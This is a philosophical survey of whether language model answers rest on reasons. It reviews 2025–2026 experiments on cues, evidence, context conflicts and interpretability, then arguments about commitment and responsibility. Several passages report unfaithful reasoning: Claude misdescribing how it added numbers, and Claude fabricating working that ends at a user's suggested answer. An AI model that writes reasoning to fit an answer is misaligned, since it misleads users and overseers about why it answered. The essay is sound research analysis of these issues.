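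Even when a model needs written steps to reach an answer, some of those steps may not affect it. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought in which a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, without comment. The model may have needed to write down most of its working, but the line with the incorrect length was not its reason for the answer.

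### A false reason and no reason

A false report of a reason shows that the stated reason is not the operative one, but not that there is no operative reason. If a juror says that the fingerprints convinced him when it was really his horoscope, he has misreported his reason, but he still has one. To show that a model's answer had no operative reason, researchers would have to rule out every other candidate. In experiments with planted cues, they count a case only when the cue seems to have changed the answer, so whenever they find that a model has stated a false reason, they have also found something else on which its answer probably depended.

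Even the first step assumes that a reason must affect the answer to be its basis. On the doxastic account, a calculation could be the basis for answer C if the model judged that it supported C, even if the professor's remark alone caused the model to give that answer. Anyone who agrees with Goldman about the superstitious lawyer will reject this, and the experiments can't show which view is right because they measure only effects.

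Some cues are reasons to believe the answer they suggest. A professor's opinion about her own subject is evidence, and so is an answer key, even a stolen one. A pupil who copies C from the key and then invents some working still has a good reason to believe that the answer is C. A model that did the same would have a good basis for its answer but would have misreported that basis. The grader cue is less straightforward, because if the automatic grader accepts only C, that is a reason to *write* C whether or not C is true. It could therefore be the reason a model claims C without being a reason to believe C.

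An answer's position could be a reason if it forms a pattern across several questions, as in Turpin's experiment. A pupil who notices that every answer so far has been B has some evidence that the next will be B too. In Young's experiment, each question came by itself with the suggested answer first, so there was no pattern to notice. The position could only be a cause, like the far right of the shoppers' display.

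Even a cue that could be a reason might affect the answer only as a cause. "A professor believes the answer is C" might make C more probable merely because it puts the letter C in the context. An experimenter could test this by keeping the letter but changing what the remark supports, for example by adding that the professor has since found a mistake in her argument. If the model switched to C just as often, it would be hard to argue that it was treating her opinion as evidence. If the effect disappeared, the remark would seem to affect the answer through its bearing on the question, as a reason does. Young used one wording for each cue, so his results do not distinguish these possibilities.

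Suppose a model chose an answer because it was listed first, and its written argument had no effect. The argument would then be a false account of why the model chose that answer, and the only other known influence, the answer's position, could not be a reason. The answer would seem to have no basis at all, like the beliefs that Jessie's brain lesion caused. But the same model might answer the next question because of a calculation it had written out.

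## Which evidence and internal states change a model's answer? Experiments from 2025 and 2026

One way to find out whether a model treats a remark as evidence is to vary how well the remark supports an answer. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, did something close to this with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models from 2024. They gave the models science questions, trivia questions and school arithmetic problems, with passages that bore on the answer in different ways, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's results for 200 science questions and 200 arithmetic problems were:

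| Passage given with the question | Science: confidence | Science: correct | Arithmetic: confidence | Arithmetic: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73.0% | 0.924 | 24.0% |
| Good supporting evidence | 0.986 | 91.5% | 0.991 | 97.0% |
| About half of that evidence | 0.948 | 82.0% | 0.960 | 77.4% |
| All of it, plus denials of half its sentences | 0.977 | 90.5% | 0.957 | 96.0% |
| The right answer, reached by luck or faulty working | 0.902 | 88.0% | 0.830 | 54.0% |
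| Sentences that conflict with the good evidence | 0.875 | 67.5% | 0.883 | 16.5% |
| Evidence for a different question | 0.861 | 70.0% | 0.890 | 19.5% |

The arithmetic result for faulty working matters most for basing. The faulty working still ended with the right number, so if GPT-4o had only copied that number, it would have done about as well as it did with correct working. It got 54% right instead of 97%, so the steps in the passage must have affected its answer too. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell less, from 95.1% to 84.3%, so it may have copied the number more often.

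Kim and colleagues compare the models with an ideal *Bayesian* reasoner, whose degrees of confidence obey the rules of probability. If P(H) is her confidence in a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) is her confidence in it given evidence E, then E

- confirms H if P(H | E) > P(H);
- disconfirms H if P(H | E) < P(H); and
- is irrelevant to H if P(H | E) = P(H).

Both models fit the first rule, since good evidence raised their confidence, but not the third. Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence on the science questions from 0.851 to 0.714, and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. Passages about a different subject caused smaller drops than passages from the same field.

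Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't quite show their further conclusion, that the models respond inconsistently to disconfirming evidence, because it records a model's confidence in whatever answer it gives, and the answer can change. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, then reads a passage against it and gives a rival answer 0.9. The model has lowered its confidence in the first answer, as a Bayesian would, but its reported confidence has risen from 0.6 to 0.9. Something like this may have happened when conflicting passages raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence on the arithmetic problems from 0.74 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. This explanation fits the result for irrelevant passages less well, because an irrelevant passage doesn't support a rival answer.

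In another test, every passage contained the right answer, but some passages were more reliable than others. One might cite an authoritative source and another an anonymous post. The models said they were more confident when the passage was more reliable, but the probabilities of their answer tokens did not rise in the same way. The effect on accuracy was mixed, and with one way of measuring confidence the models did better with the less reputable sources. So a source's credibility affected the models' stated confidence, but it is less clear that it affected which answer they chose.

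### A document against what the model has learned

What a model reads can also conflict with what it learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested such conflicts on five models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question followed a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

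When the conversation already contained their own earlier answer and the user then said that a new source disagreed, they resisted more, and the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Claude also switched to the false answer more often for less well-known subjects, doing so for 95.3% of those with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 71.7% of those with the most.

The instructions mattered more than either of these. In a further test with 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told all five models to use only the document, and they followed the false sentence almost every time. He then left the false sentence in place but told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Claude followed the false sentence 7.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 6.1%, but Llama 4 Maverick still followed it 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

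This makes it doubtful that Claude judged the false sentences to be true when it repeated them 99.1% of the time. It may have treated the questions as a comprehension test, in which a pupil gives the answer in the text whether or not she believes it. Much like the cue about the automatic grader, the false sentence would then be Claude's reason for *writing* a director's name, not for believing that he directed the film. An experiment on basing therefore has to ask the model for its own view and then vary how trustworthy the document is, whereas Jeripity Venkata's second instruction changed both at once.

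Models may hold on more firmly to well-known facts only because they have learned a stronger link between, for example, a famous film and its director, so this firmness doesn't show that they are being rational. Facts that change over time are a better test. A reasonable person would accept a report that a country has a new prime minister more readily than a report that an old novel has a different author. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments by Marjanović and colleagues that found the reverse, with models harder to persuade about changeable facts. Jeripity Venkata found that how often people edited a subject's entry in Wikidata, an online database, had no effect, but nearly all his questions were about facts that don't change.

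Irrelevant text can also determine whether a model follows the context. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 open models that, for example, the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Changing only the wording of the question made one model, Qwen3-14B, give the answer it had learned in training 95 percentage points more often. One wording began "Of course", which might suggest that the user wants the familiar answer, so this result alone doesn't show that the model was unreasonable.

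The effect of irrelevant text is harder to defend. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia 2.8B, a small model trained only to predict text, gave the false capital 93% of the time instead of 29%. Some other models became less likely to give it, by as much as 38.8 points. A passage that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models more likely to accept it. Irrelevant text could have just as large an effect, but the direction varied between models. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and the strongest models may be less affected by irrelevant text.

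### Finding and changing an internal state

Changing the text can show that Anna's marks affect a prediction, but not how they affect it. To study the steps in between, researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to particular concepts, and then change them. If h is the list of activations at one point in the model, and v is a pattern that corresponds to Texas, the simplest intervention is

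h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the pattern, and a negative α weakens it. Subtracting the pattern for Texas and adding the one for California replaces the first concept with the second, and the model then continues computing from the altered activations.

The patterns are hard to find because a single number in the list usually has many unrelated roles. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The substitute has 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at any time. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they trace which features strengthen which others in producing the answer. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, and they test it by suppressing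 or adding features in that model.

In their first example, the model completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have learned to write "Austin" after sentences of this kind. The diagram contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin", but "Dallas" was also connected directly to "Austin".

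The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The sentence still mentioned Dallas, but the model now completed it with "Sacramento". This is close to the intervention that McCain's definition of basing requires, since it changes one internal state and leaves the prompt alone. It is good evidence that the two-step route can determine the answer, though the direct connection may also contribute.

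In the next example, the model's explanation of its answer did not match how it had computed it. Asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had used two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other used the final digits to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers think that it learned to give such explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

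The explanation is wrong about the method but right that the model got 95 by adding 36 and 59. A person who misdescribed her mental arithmetic would still have based her answer on the two numbers. Her method would matter to whether she had based it on them *properly*, as it did for Miss Improper with her tea leaves, but the model's hidden method looks sound enough.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

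In a third example, the model's written working gives a false account of how it got its answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and agreed with him.

The diagram suggested that the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When the user's suggested answer was changed, the model's written working consistently ended at the new answer. On a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, the model sometimes hesitated but always ended with the correct answer, whatever the user had suggested.

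The example also shows a weakness in experiments that alter a model's written steps. The model wrote 0.8 because it would lead to 4, so an earlier influence had already fixed the final answer, even though the step helped to produce it. If someone changed 0.8 to 0.6 in the working, the model might well write 3, and the step would then seem to be its reason for the answer.

The user's remark, like an answer key, was some reason to accept his answer. If the model treated the remark as a reason, its answer had a basis, and the model misreported that basis in its working. The diagram does not show whether it did. The method leaves out how attention selects which earlier words to use, so Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why the model relied on the remark.

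The researchers report that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these diagrams show only a small fraction of what the model does. The three examples are therefore evidence that such processes occur in this model, but not of how often they occur. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

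### States a model can put into words

If some internal states are steps on the way to an answer, a model might be able to report them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states of this kind in newer Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in the activations partway through the model would affect what it writes, now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate

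J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at that layer for the token at position t, and h_final,t′ for those at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The average is over positions in a thousand texts. Combined with the model's final scoring step, it gives a pattern for every token in the vocabulary that makes the model more disposed, across many contexts, to write that token. The researchers call the part of the activations that a small number of these patterns can make up the *J-space*.

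The J-space often contained steps that the model did not write down. When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" was active although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

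The spider pattern might have contained some information about the answer, in which case the swap could have worked by replacing 8 with 6 directly. To check this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself. The concept swaps took effect earlier in the model's layers, by about 17% of its depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

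The same states affected what the model could report. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active before it answered, and replacing that pattern with the one for "rugby" made the model say "Rugby". In another experiment, they told the model that they might have implanted a thought in it, then added a pattern such as "lightning" while it read the prompt. The model named the right concept in most trials. But they had written the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, so the result does not show that the model could tell whether there was one.

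These results make it more plausible that a model can sometimes report its reasons, because it can sometimes name a state that carries a step of its reasoning. But naming a concept doesn't explain what part it played in the answer. A closer test would ask the model why it answered 6 after the swap, and check whether it mentioned an ant. Even if it did, it might have worked backwards from the 6, as an outsider could, since most people know that ants have six legs. The experimenter would need a case where the reason can't be guessed from the answer.

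Some information affects what a model writes without being in this reportable form. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with short lines, it broke the new lines at about the right length, though no number appeared in the J-space. When it was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear there, and changing them changed the answer. So a model may use a fact without having it ready to report, then bring it into the J-space when asked. Its report of the line's length could be correct and still not establish what determined where the line broke.

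The researchers also suppressed the J-space by removing the ten strongest patterns at each position. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and answer many factual questions, but it did much worse on questions that required an intermediate step it didn't write out. Suppression hurt arithmetic less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps serve a function the J-space would otherwise have to serve. This fits the finding that models need a chain of thought mainly for problems they can't solve without one.

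### Premise or correlate?

Finding a pattern labelled "spider" doesn't show whether it is part of the model's reasoning or merely accompanies it. In another experiment that illustrates this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. The "Spanish" pattern was active in both tasks but made a difference only to the first.

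Changing a pattern gives better evidence that it affects the answer than finding it does, provided that the change affects nothing else that matters. This is hard to guarantee because a label such as "Texas" only roughly summarizes what activates a feature. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds mainly to the state's laws and government. Some swaps also need stronger activations than the model would normally produce, so the answer might change because the intervention was unnatural.

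Gurnee and colleagues tested which part of the activations affected the answer. They used a second method to construct patterns for the unspoken concepts, then split each pattern into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variation in the pattern, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space. This is strong evidence that the J-space part helps cause the answer in these tasks, though it accounts for at most a tenth of the total variation in the model's activations. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

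That last limit matters for basing because a premise is usually a whole proposition. To conclude that the answer is 8, a thinker must judge that the animal *is* a spider, not just have the concept of a spider in mind. Even a judgement that causes another need not be a premise for it, as Boghossian's example of the depressive shows.

The best evidence that these states work like premises comes from an experiment that used the same swap with several questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. A premise contributes to different conclusions when the question changes, whereas the depressive's thought about fun leads to the same gloomy thought whatever he is trying to find out. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right answer for the new item in 76 of 192 trials,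 and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The swaps alone can't rule out that the model had learned a separate link for each pairing of a country with a kind of question, which would also produce the right answers.

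## Two arguments of 2026 that model outputs are not based on reasons

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another inside a model, the model's answers often changed much as they would if a premise had changed. Two arguments from 2026 nevertheless conclude that model outputs are not based on reasons. One starts from an experiment in which a model's choices and its explanations of them succeeded at different rates. The other starts from the idea that only someone who can take on a commitment can be guided by a reason.

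### Choices and explanations that come apart

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) used two engineering tasks to test the common assumption that a good explanation is a sign that whoever gives it understands what they are doing. In each round, a model read some measurements, wrote a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose one change from a fixed list and then saw the result. Each trial had ten rounds. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5, set to always write its most probable token, and GPT-5.2 served as a check.

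The first task was compiler optimisation. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and some translations run faster than others. The model tried to speed up ten small numerical programs by choosing among 12 options, such as processing several numbers at once ("vectorising" a loop). It had only indirect evidence of what was happening in the processor: the number of instructions completed per clock cycle, how often data was missing from the processor's fast memory (the "cache miss" rate), and how often the processor incorrectly predicted which way the program would branch.

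In the second task, the model tuned the settings that control how a neural network learns. The network was a small image classifier with about 530,000 weights, and the model chose among 24 changes to the network's training. It had much more direct information about what was going wrong than in the first task, including the network's error and the size of its *gradients*, the figures used in training to calculate how far to adjust each weight.

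Chacón Sartori scored a choice as successful if it improved the result, and an explanation as successful if the measurements changed as the hypothesis predicted.

| Task | Choices that succeeded | Explanations that succeeded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimisation | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Tuning a network | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

One of the ten programs, jacobi-2d, illustrates the compiler result. The model proposed vectorising it to reduce cache misses. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but its cache miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%. Chacón Sartori thinks the gain came from something he didn't measure, perhaps the processor fetching data in advance.

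In his example from the tuning task, by contrast, the model's diagnosis fit the measurements but its fix was followed by a worse result. In the third round, the model wrote that switching to a training method called SGD had made learning unstable, and the gradients had in fact become much larger and the error more erratic. The model then capped the size of the gradients, a change known as gradient clipping. The network's error on images held back for testing rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

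He concludes that language models systematically lack proper basing relations. In the compiler task, correct actions were unconnected to correct explanations, and in the tuning task, correct diagnoses didn't lead to effective remedies. He thinks the "because of" relation that basing requires is missing in both tasks.

### How firm the numbers are

The two differences in the table are 61 points apart (95% confidence interval 33.1 to 91.3), so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Chacón Sartori also estimates that each success rate for explanations could be off by 10 to 15 points. A measurement can happen to change as predicted, and a correct hypothesis can concern something too small to show up in the measurements.

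He suspects that the reversal has to do with how much the model could observe, but the tasks also differed in their number of options, their complexity, and how reliable the advice in the model's training text was likely to be. Separating these factors would require changing one of them within a single task, for example by making the measurements in the tuning task less informative. He says that two tasks can show that such a reversal is possible, but not that it is common.

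He repeated each compiler configuration 20 times but gives no number of repetitions for the tuning task, so its 60% and 90% could come from six and nine successes in a single trial of ten rounds. He also seems to have judged the two example explanations by different standards. The jacobi-2d explanation failed because a predicted drop in cache misses did not occur, while the tuning explanation succeeded because it correctly described something that had already happened, which the model could read from the gradient figures. The tuning explanation might also have failed if he had checked whether clipping made training stable again.

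He reports much lower success rates in an appendix, where he varied how many earlier rounds the model was shown. Its compiler choices succeeded 33.3% of the time on average with five rounds, the best setting, and 20.0% with ten. He does not explain how these figures fit with the 72% in his main result.

In the same appendix, he reports that giving the models more time to reason reduced what he calls the paradox rate from 50% to 20% but didn't improve their optimisation. If this rate counts successful choices with failed explanations, it could have fallen because the explanations improved or because fewer choices succeeded. The model with extended thinking had the lowest paradox rate and the worst performance, so the fall is not clear evidence of better explanations.

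### Whether the choices lacked a basis

Chacón Sartori proposes three requirements for saying that an artificial system understands what it is doing:

1. *Coherence*: its reasoning is internally consistent.
2. *Grounding*: its explanations track the causes that can be observed at work.
3. *Basing*: it acts correctly because of its correct explanations, and does not merely act correctly while also having them.

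He takes the required answer format to guarantee coherence, so he does not measure it. He also avoids the question of whether models have beliefs by applying all three terms to what a system does, not to any inner experience.

His third requirement relates an explanation to an action, while the basing relation for which he cites Korcz relates a belief to a reason. This difference is not a serious problem by itself, since people act for reasons as well as believe for them. The finance minister's wish to reduce obesity can be her operative reason for a sugar tax. But his argument overlooks that it would still be her reason if the tax had no effect on obesity.

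An action, like a belief, can be based on a bad reason, and it can succeed even if that reason is false. People once drained marshes because they thought bad air from them caused malaria. Draining the marshes did reduce malaria, because mosquitoes bred there. Their explanation was wrong, but it was still their reason for draining the marshes. Similarly, Claude may have vectorised jacobi-2d because it "expected" fewer cache misses, even if something else made the program faster.

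A remedy that fails can still be based on a correct diagnosis. Chacón Sartori considers the parallel of a doctor who can identify a disease but cannot treat it. He replies that a skilled doctor knows she can't treat it and refers the patient to someone else, whereas the model recommends a change just as confidently when it is unlikely to work. That would be a serious fault in how the model judges its own abilities, though he reports no measure of its confidence. The recommendation could still be based on the diagnosis, just as a doctor who overestimates a drug still prescribes it because of her diagnosis.

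The tuning example gives some evidence of basing. The model wrote that the gradients were too large and immediately chose, from a list of 24 changes, one that limits their size. We would expect this if the diagnosis influenced the choice. The evidence is weak because the measurements could have led to both the diagnosis and the remedy, but the example doesn't suggest that the two were unconnected.

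The success rates cannot show whether they were connected. Let A be the share of rounds in which the choice succeeded and E the share in which the explanation did. If the same rounds produced both figures, then the share in which both succeeded is at least

A + E − 1

For the tuning task, this is 0.60 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.50, so a correct explanation accompanied a successful choice in at least half the rounds. A and E would be the same whether the choice depended on the explanation in all of those rounds or in none of them.

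To find out whether the explanation affects the model's choice, an experimenter would have to change the explanation but not the measurements. In this loop the hypothesis comes before the choice, so one could replace "too many cache misses" with "too many wrong guesses about branches" and see whether the model still chose to vectorise. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues made changes of this kind to chains of thought and found that the effect varied greatly from task to task. Chacón Sartori did not change any explanations, and he ends by calling for ways to measure the basing relation.

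His best reply would appeal to how often the model succeeded when its explanation was wrong. In the compiler task, the explanation failed in 59% of rounds, and the choice must have succeeded in at least (0.72 − 0.41)/0.59 of these, or about 53%. He could say that false hypotheses would have led to more bad choices if they had been guiding the model. More likely, he could argue, the model had absorbed good habits from decades of writing about compilers, and these habits produced the choices without the hypotheses affecting them. That would fit his view that the choices succeeded because training had given the model useful rules of thumb.

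The suspicion is reasonable, especially given the other evidence that models sometimes write reasoning to fit an answer. But the same writing often includes a good technique with a bad explanation of why it works. A model that reasoned from the bad explanation to the good technique would succeed just as often, as the people who drained marshes did. So the reply is a reason to run the missing experiment, but we can't predict the result from it.

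Even if that experiment showed that the hypotheses had no effect, the choices might still have a basis that the model had misreported. Chacón Sartori's account of *tacit experts* allows for this. In his example, a master craftsman knows where to strike the chisel but can't say why. He says that she has basing without a correct explanation, because her actions flow reliably from her experience, whereas a language model always has an explanation, but one disconnected from the real source of its success. But if her experience can be the basis for her action, basing doesn't require an explanation, contrary to his third requirement. He would then need to say why rules of thumb learned in training can't be a basis for the model's choices in the same way. The difference might be that her experience gave her some awareness of what makes a stroke right, but his experiment doesn't test for that.

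He also argues that if a model's outputs were based on accumulated evidence, they should improve as it gets more feedback, but showing it ten earlier rounds gave worse results than showing it five. However, a person who bases her decisions on evidence may also do worse with more of it, particularly when the measurements are as noisy as these. On one program, the success rate fell from 50% to 0% when the model was given more rounds, and on another it rose from 0% to 40%. Unless those changes were noise, the extra feedback affected what the model chose.

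### Sampling and commitment

According to the other argument, a model could respond perfectly to every change in the evidence and still not be guided by reasons. A better experiment on explanations would not answer this argument. The argument also doesn't depend on where a model's beliefs are stored, so the failure of the argument from frozen weights would not refute it.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, puts it forward as part of a case against holding language models morally responsible:

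1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent like this has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Models built on the transformer lack both intrinsic intentionality and that ability.
5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

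*Intentionality* is the property of being about something. A mental or physical state has intrinsic intentionality if it means something to whoever is in it, as when someone thinks there is a dog in the yard. Its intentionality is derived if its meaning comes only from people who interpret it. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to the thermometer.

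Keshet defends the fourth step by claiming that a model's outputs are "neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons". He points out that a model may give different answers to the same question because the software picks tokens at random, and that picking at random is not choosing. An action is free because it belongs to the agent, not because it is unpredictable.

He is right about randomness, but this does not show that the rest of the process isn't guided by reasons. The random step uses probabilities that the model has already computed, and those may depend on Anna's marks. Chacón Sartori's experiments removed the random step by always taking the most probable token. If a model isn't guided by reasons, the explanation must lie in how it computes the probabilities.

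Keshet argues that training rewards a model for matching statistical patterns in text, not for grasping meaning. He extends this to models that write out several lines of reasoning and select the one that seems best, arguing that they select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score and never recognise one line as a better reason than another. His description of the process may be correct, but his conclusion also requires the premise that statistical selection rules out recognising reasons. A person's brain cells fire according to electrical and chemical laws that don't involve reasons, and she can still recognise reasons.

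Keshet uses an example about promises to show what is missing. A model may assert that people ought to keep their promises and later, in another context, justify breaking one. Keshet says that it has no capacity to reconcile the two claims or treat either as binding. A person who made both claims would at least owe an explanation. But if each conversation involves a separate agent, perhaps no one made both. The inconsistency would be more worrying within a single conversation, if the model could not give up either claim when someone pointed out the conflict. Keshet reports no experiment on this.

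More importantly, moral responsibility may require much more than basing does. A child who infers that his friend is behind the hedge is not morally responsible in the way an adult is, but he has a reason for what he believes. To extend Keshet's conclusion to basing, one would have to show that only something that can answer for what it does can be guided by reasons.

### The game of giving and asking for reasons

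*Inferentialism*, a theory of meaning that Robert Brandom developed from the work of Wilfrid Sellars, could supply that connection. Sellars held that to credit someone with knowledge is to place her in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Brandom describes this practice as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts a claim commits herself to it, and others keep track of what she is committed to and whether she is entitled to it. If they challenge her, she must defend her claim or withdraw it.

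Someone who makes an assertion commits herself to more than the sentence she utters. In an example from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a person who says that Paris is the capital of France also commits herself to its being a city in France, and she can't coherently deny that while maintaining her original claim. We can test whether a model contradicts itself in this way. Inferentialists who deny that models make assertions say that passing the test would not be enough for a model to count as making them.

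Sambrotta (2026) bases his argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* on the difference between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. Children learn to speak among people who treat what they say as right or wrong and hold them to it. Models also receive corrections, such as low ratings from people, but Sambrotta thinks these only adjust the statistical patterns in what the models write. He concludes that models' claims are simulations of assertions. A model may even withdraw a claim when challenged, but nobody has taken on the commitment that would make it an assertion.

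A critic could reply that correction changes a child's brain too, and that calling the change in the model statistical doesn't show that it is the wrong kind of change. Fenoglio (2026) answers in *Asymmetric Communication* that the difference lies in the speaker's position, not in anything inside the speaker. To take on a commitment, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction them, and in which they bear the consequences of losing their entitlement. People treat a model's outputs as moves in this practice, but only people decide how much those moves count and answer for relying on them. He therefore holds that no evidence about a model's behaviour could show that it has taken on a commitment. He leaves open whether future institutions might put artificial systems in that position.

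Not everyone who starts from Brandom reaches this conclusion. *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni 2025) argues that an AI system can inhabit the space of reasons if it can play the game, and that the complexity of neural networks does not rule this out. On the related question of meaning, *Do Large Language Models Defend Inferentialist Semantics?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) argues that Brandom's theory suits language models well, though it acknowledges tensions. So the theory alone doesn't exclude models. Whether they are excluded depends on whether playing the game is something a system does or a standing that others must give it.

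If basing is something a system does, one can look for it. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, took an answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, then told the model to suppose that research had contradicted one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it did not clearly withdraw anything. One answer is only an illustration. It is just as easy to imagine a model that clearly withdrew its claim, though on Fenoglio's view neither result would matter.

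If it is a standing, its connection to basing is harder to see. If someone challenged the verdicts of Turri's jurors Miss Knowit and Miss Not, both could cite the evidence from the trial, and anyone keeping score would count both as committed and entitled. But only Miss Knowit believes her verdict because of that evidence. Having the right standing is therefore not enough to base a belief on a reason.

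An inferentialist could reply that the other jurors would stop counting Miss Not as entitled to her belief if they found out why she really holds it. That is plausible, but they would be discovering a fact about what moved her that was already true before they knew it. If so, a similar fact might hold of a model that nobody regards as a player. Fenoglio could answer that nothing can be a reason *for* a system that belongs to no such practice. Anyone who accepts this answer should conclude that a model bases nothing on reasons, but should also be ready to say the same of an animal that nobody holds to account.

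### Weak reasons-responsiveness

In their 1998 account of moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza connect agency with reasons in a different way, by asking how an agent's actions would change if her reasons did. An agent is *weakly reasons-responsive* if she has an internal mechanism that can recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise in at least one other possible situation, and she would then act on it. Suppose a man ignores his doctor's advice to stop smoking, but would stop if he learned that his smoke was harming his baby. He is weakly reasons-responsive, though he often fails to act on good reasons.

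Sekatskaya (2026) claims in *Against Coercion* that current models arguably already show some responsiveness of this kind. They form their own subgoals to carry out a user's request, and they must balance instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless when these conflict. She compares this balancing to commenting on a friend's mediocre novel, where no exact rule determines how honest to be. She argues that a model must track what the user wants to strike this balance, and that if a system can respond to someone else's reasons, it is unclear why it couldn't respond to its own.

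Her claim relies on *functionalism*, the view that mental states are defined by what causes them and what they cause, regardless of what they are made of. On this view, if an internal state of a model plays the same causal role as a person's belief, it is a belief. Like Goldstein and Levinstein, she thinks that training a system to predict text may produce more than a text predictor.

Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. That may be true, but Sekatskaya's functionalism concerns the causal roles of a system's internal states, which can differ between systems that give the same outputs. Keshet also says that complex internal organisation is not enough, but he supports this mainly by repeating that intrinsic meaning and ownership are missing. He agrees with Fischer and Ravizza that a responsible agent must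 respond to reasons, and that she can do so even if earlier causes determine her actions, but he denies that models recognise reasons *as reasons*.

Both sides accept that being guided by a reason involves recognising it. They disagree about whether recognising a reason takes more than an internal state with the right causal role. Keshet thinks the state must also mean something to the system itself, and inferentialists such as Sambrotta think the system must belong to a practice in which it is answerable. Sekatskaya thinks the causal role is enough. More examples of models changing their answers won't settle this, because all of them can accept the examples.

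They might make progress by saying which causal role is the right one. Behaving differently in another situation can't be enough, since a thermostat does that when the room warms up. The word "recognise" is meant to exclude the thermostat, but Sekatskaya doesn't say in detail what a model's state would have to do to count as recognising a reason. She cites the Claude workspace experiments as decisive evidence of something like deliberation. The experiments show that internal concepts can influence an answer, but it is less clear that the model treats one thought as supporting another.

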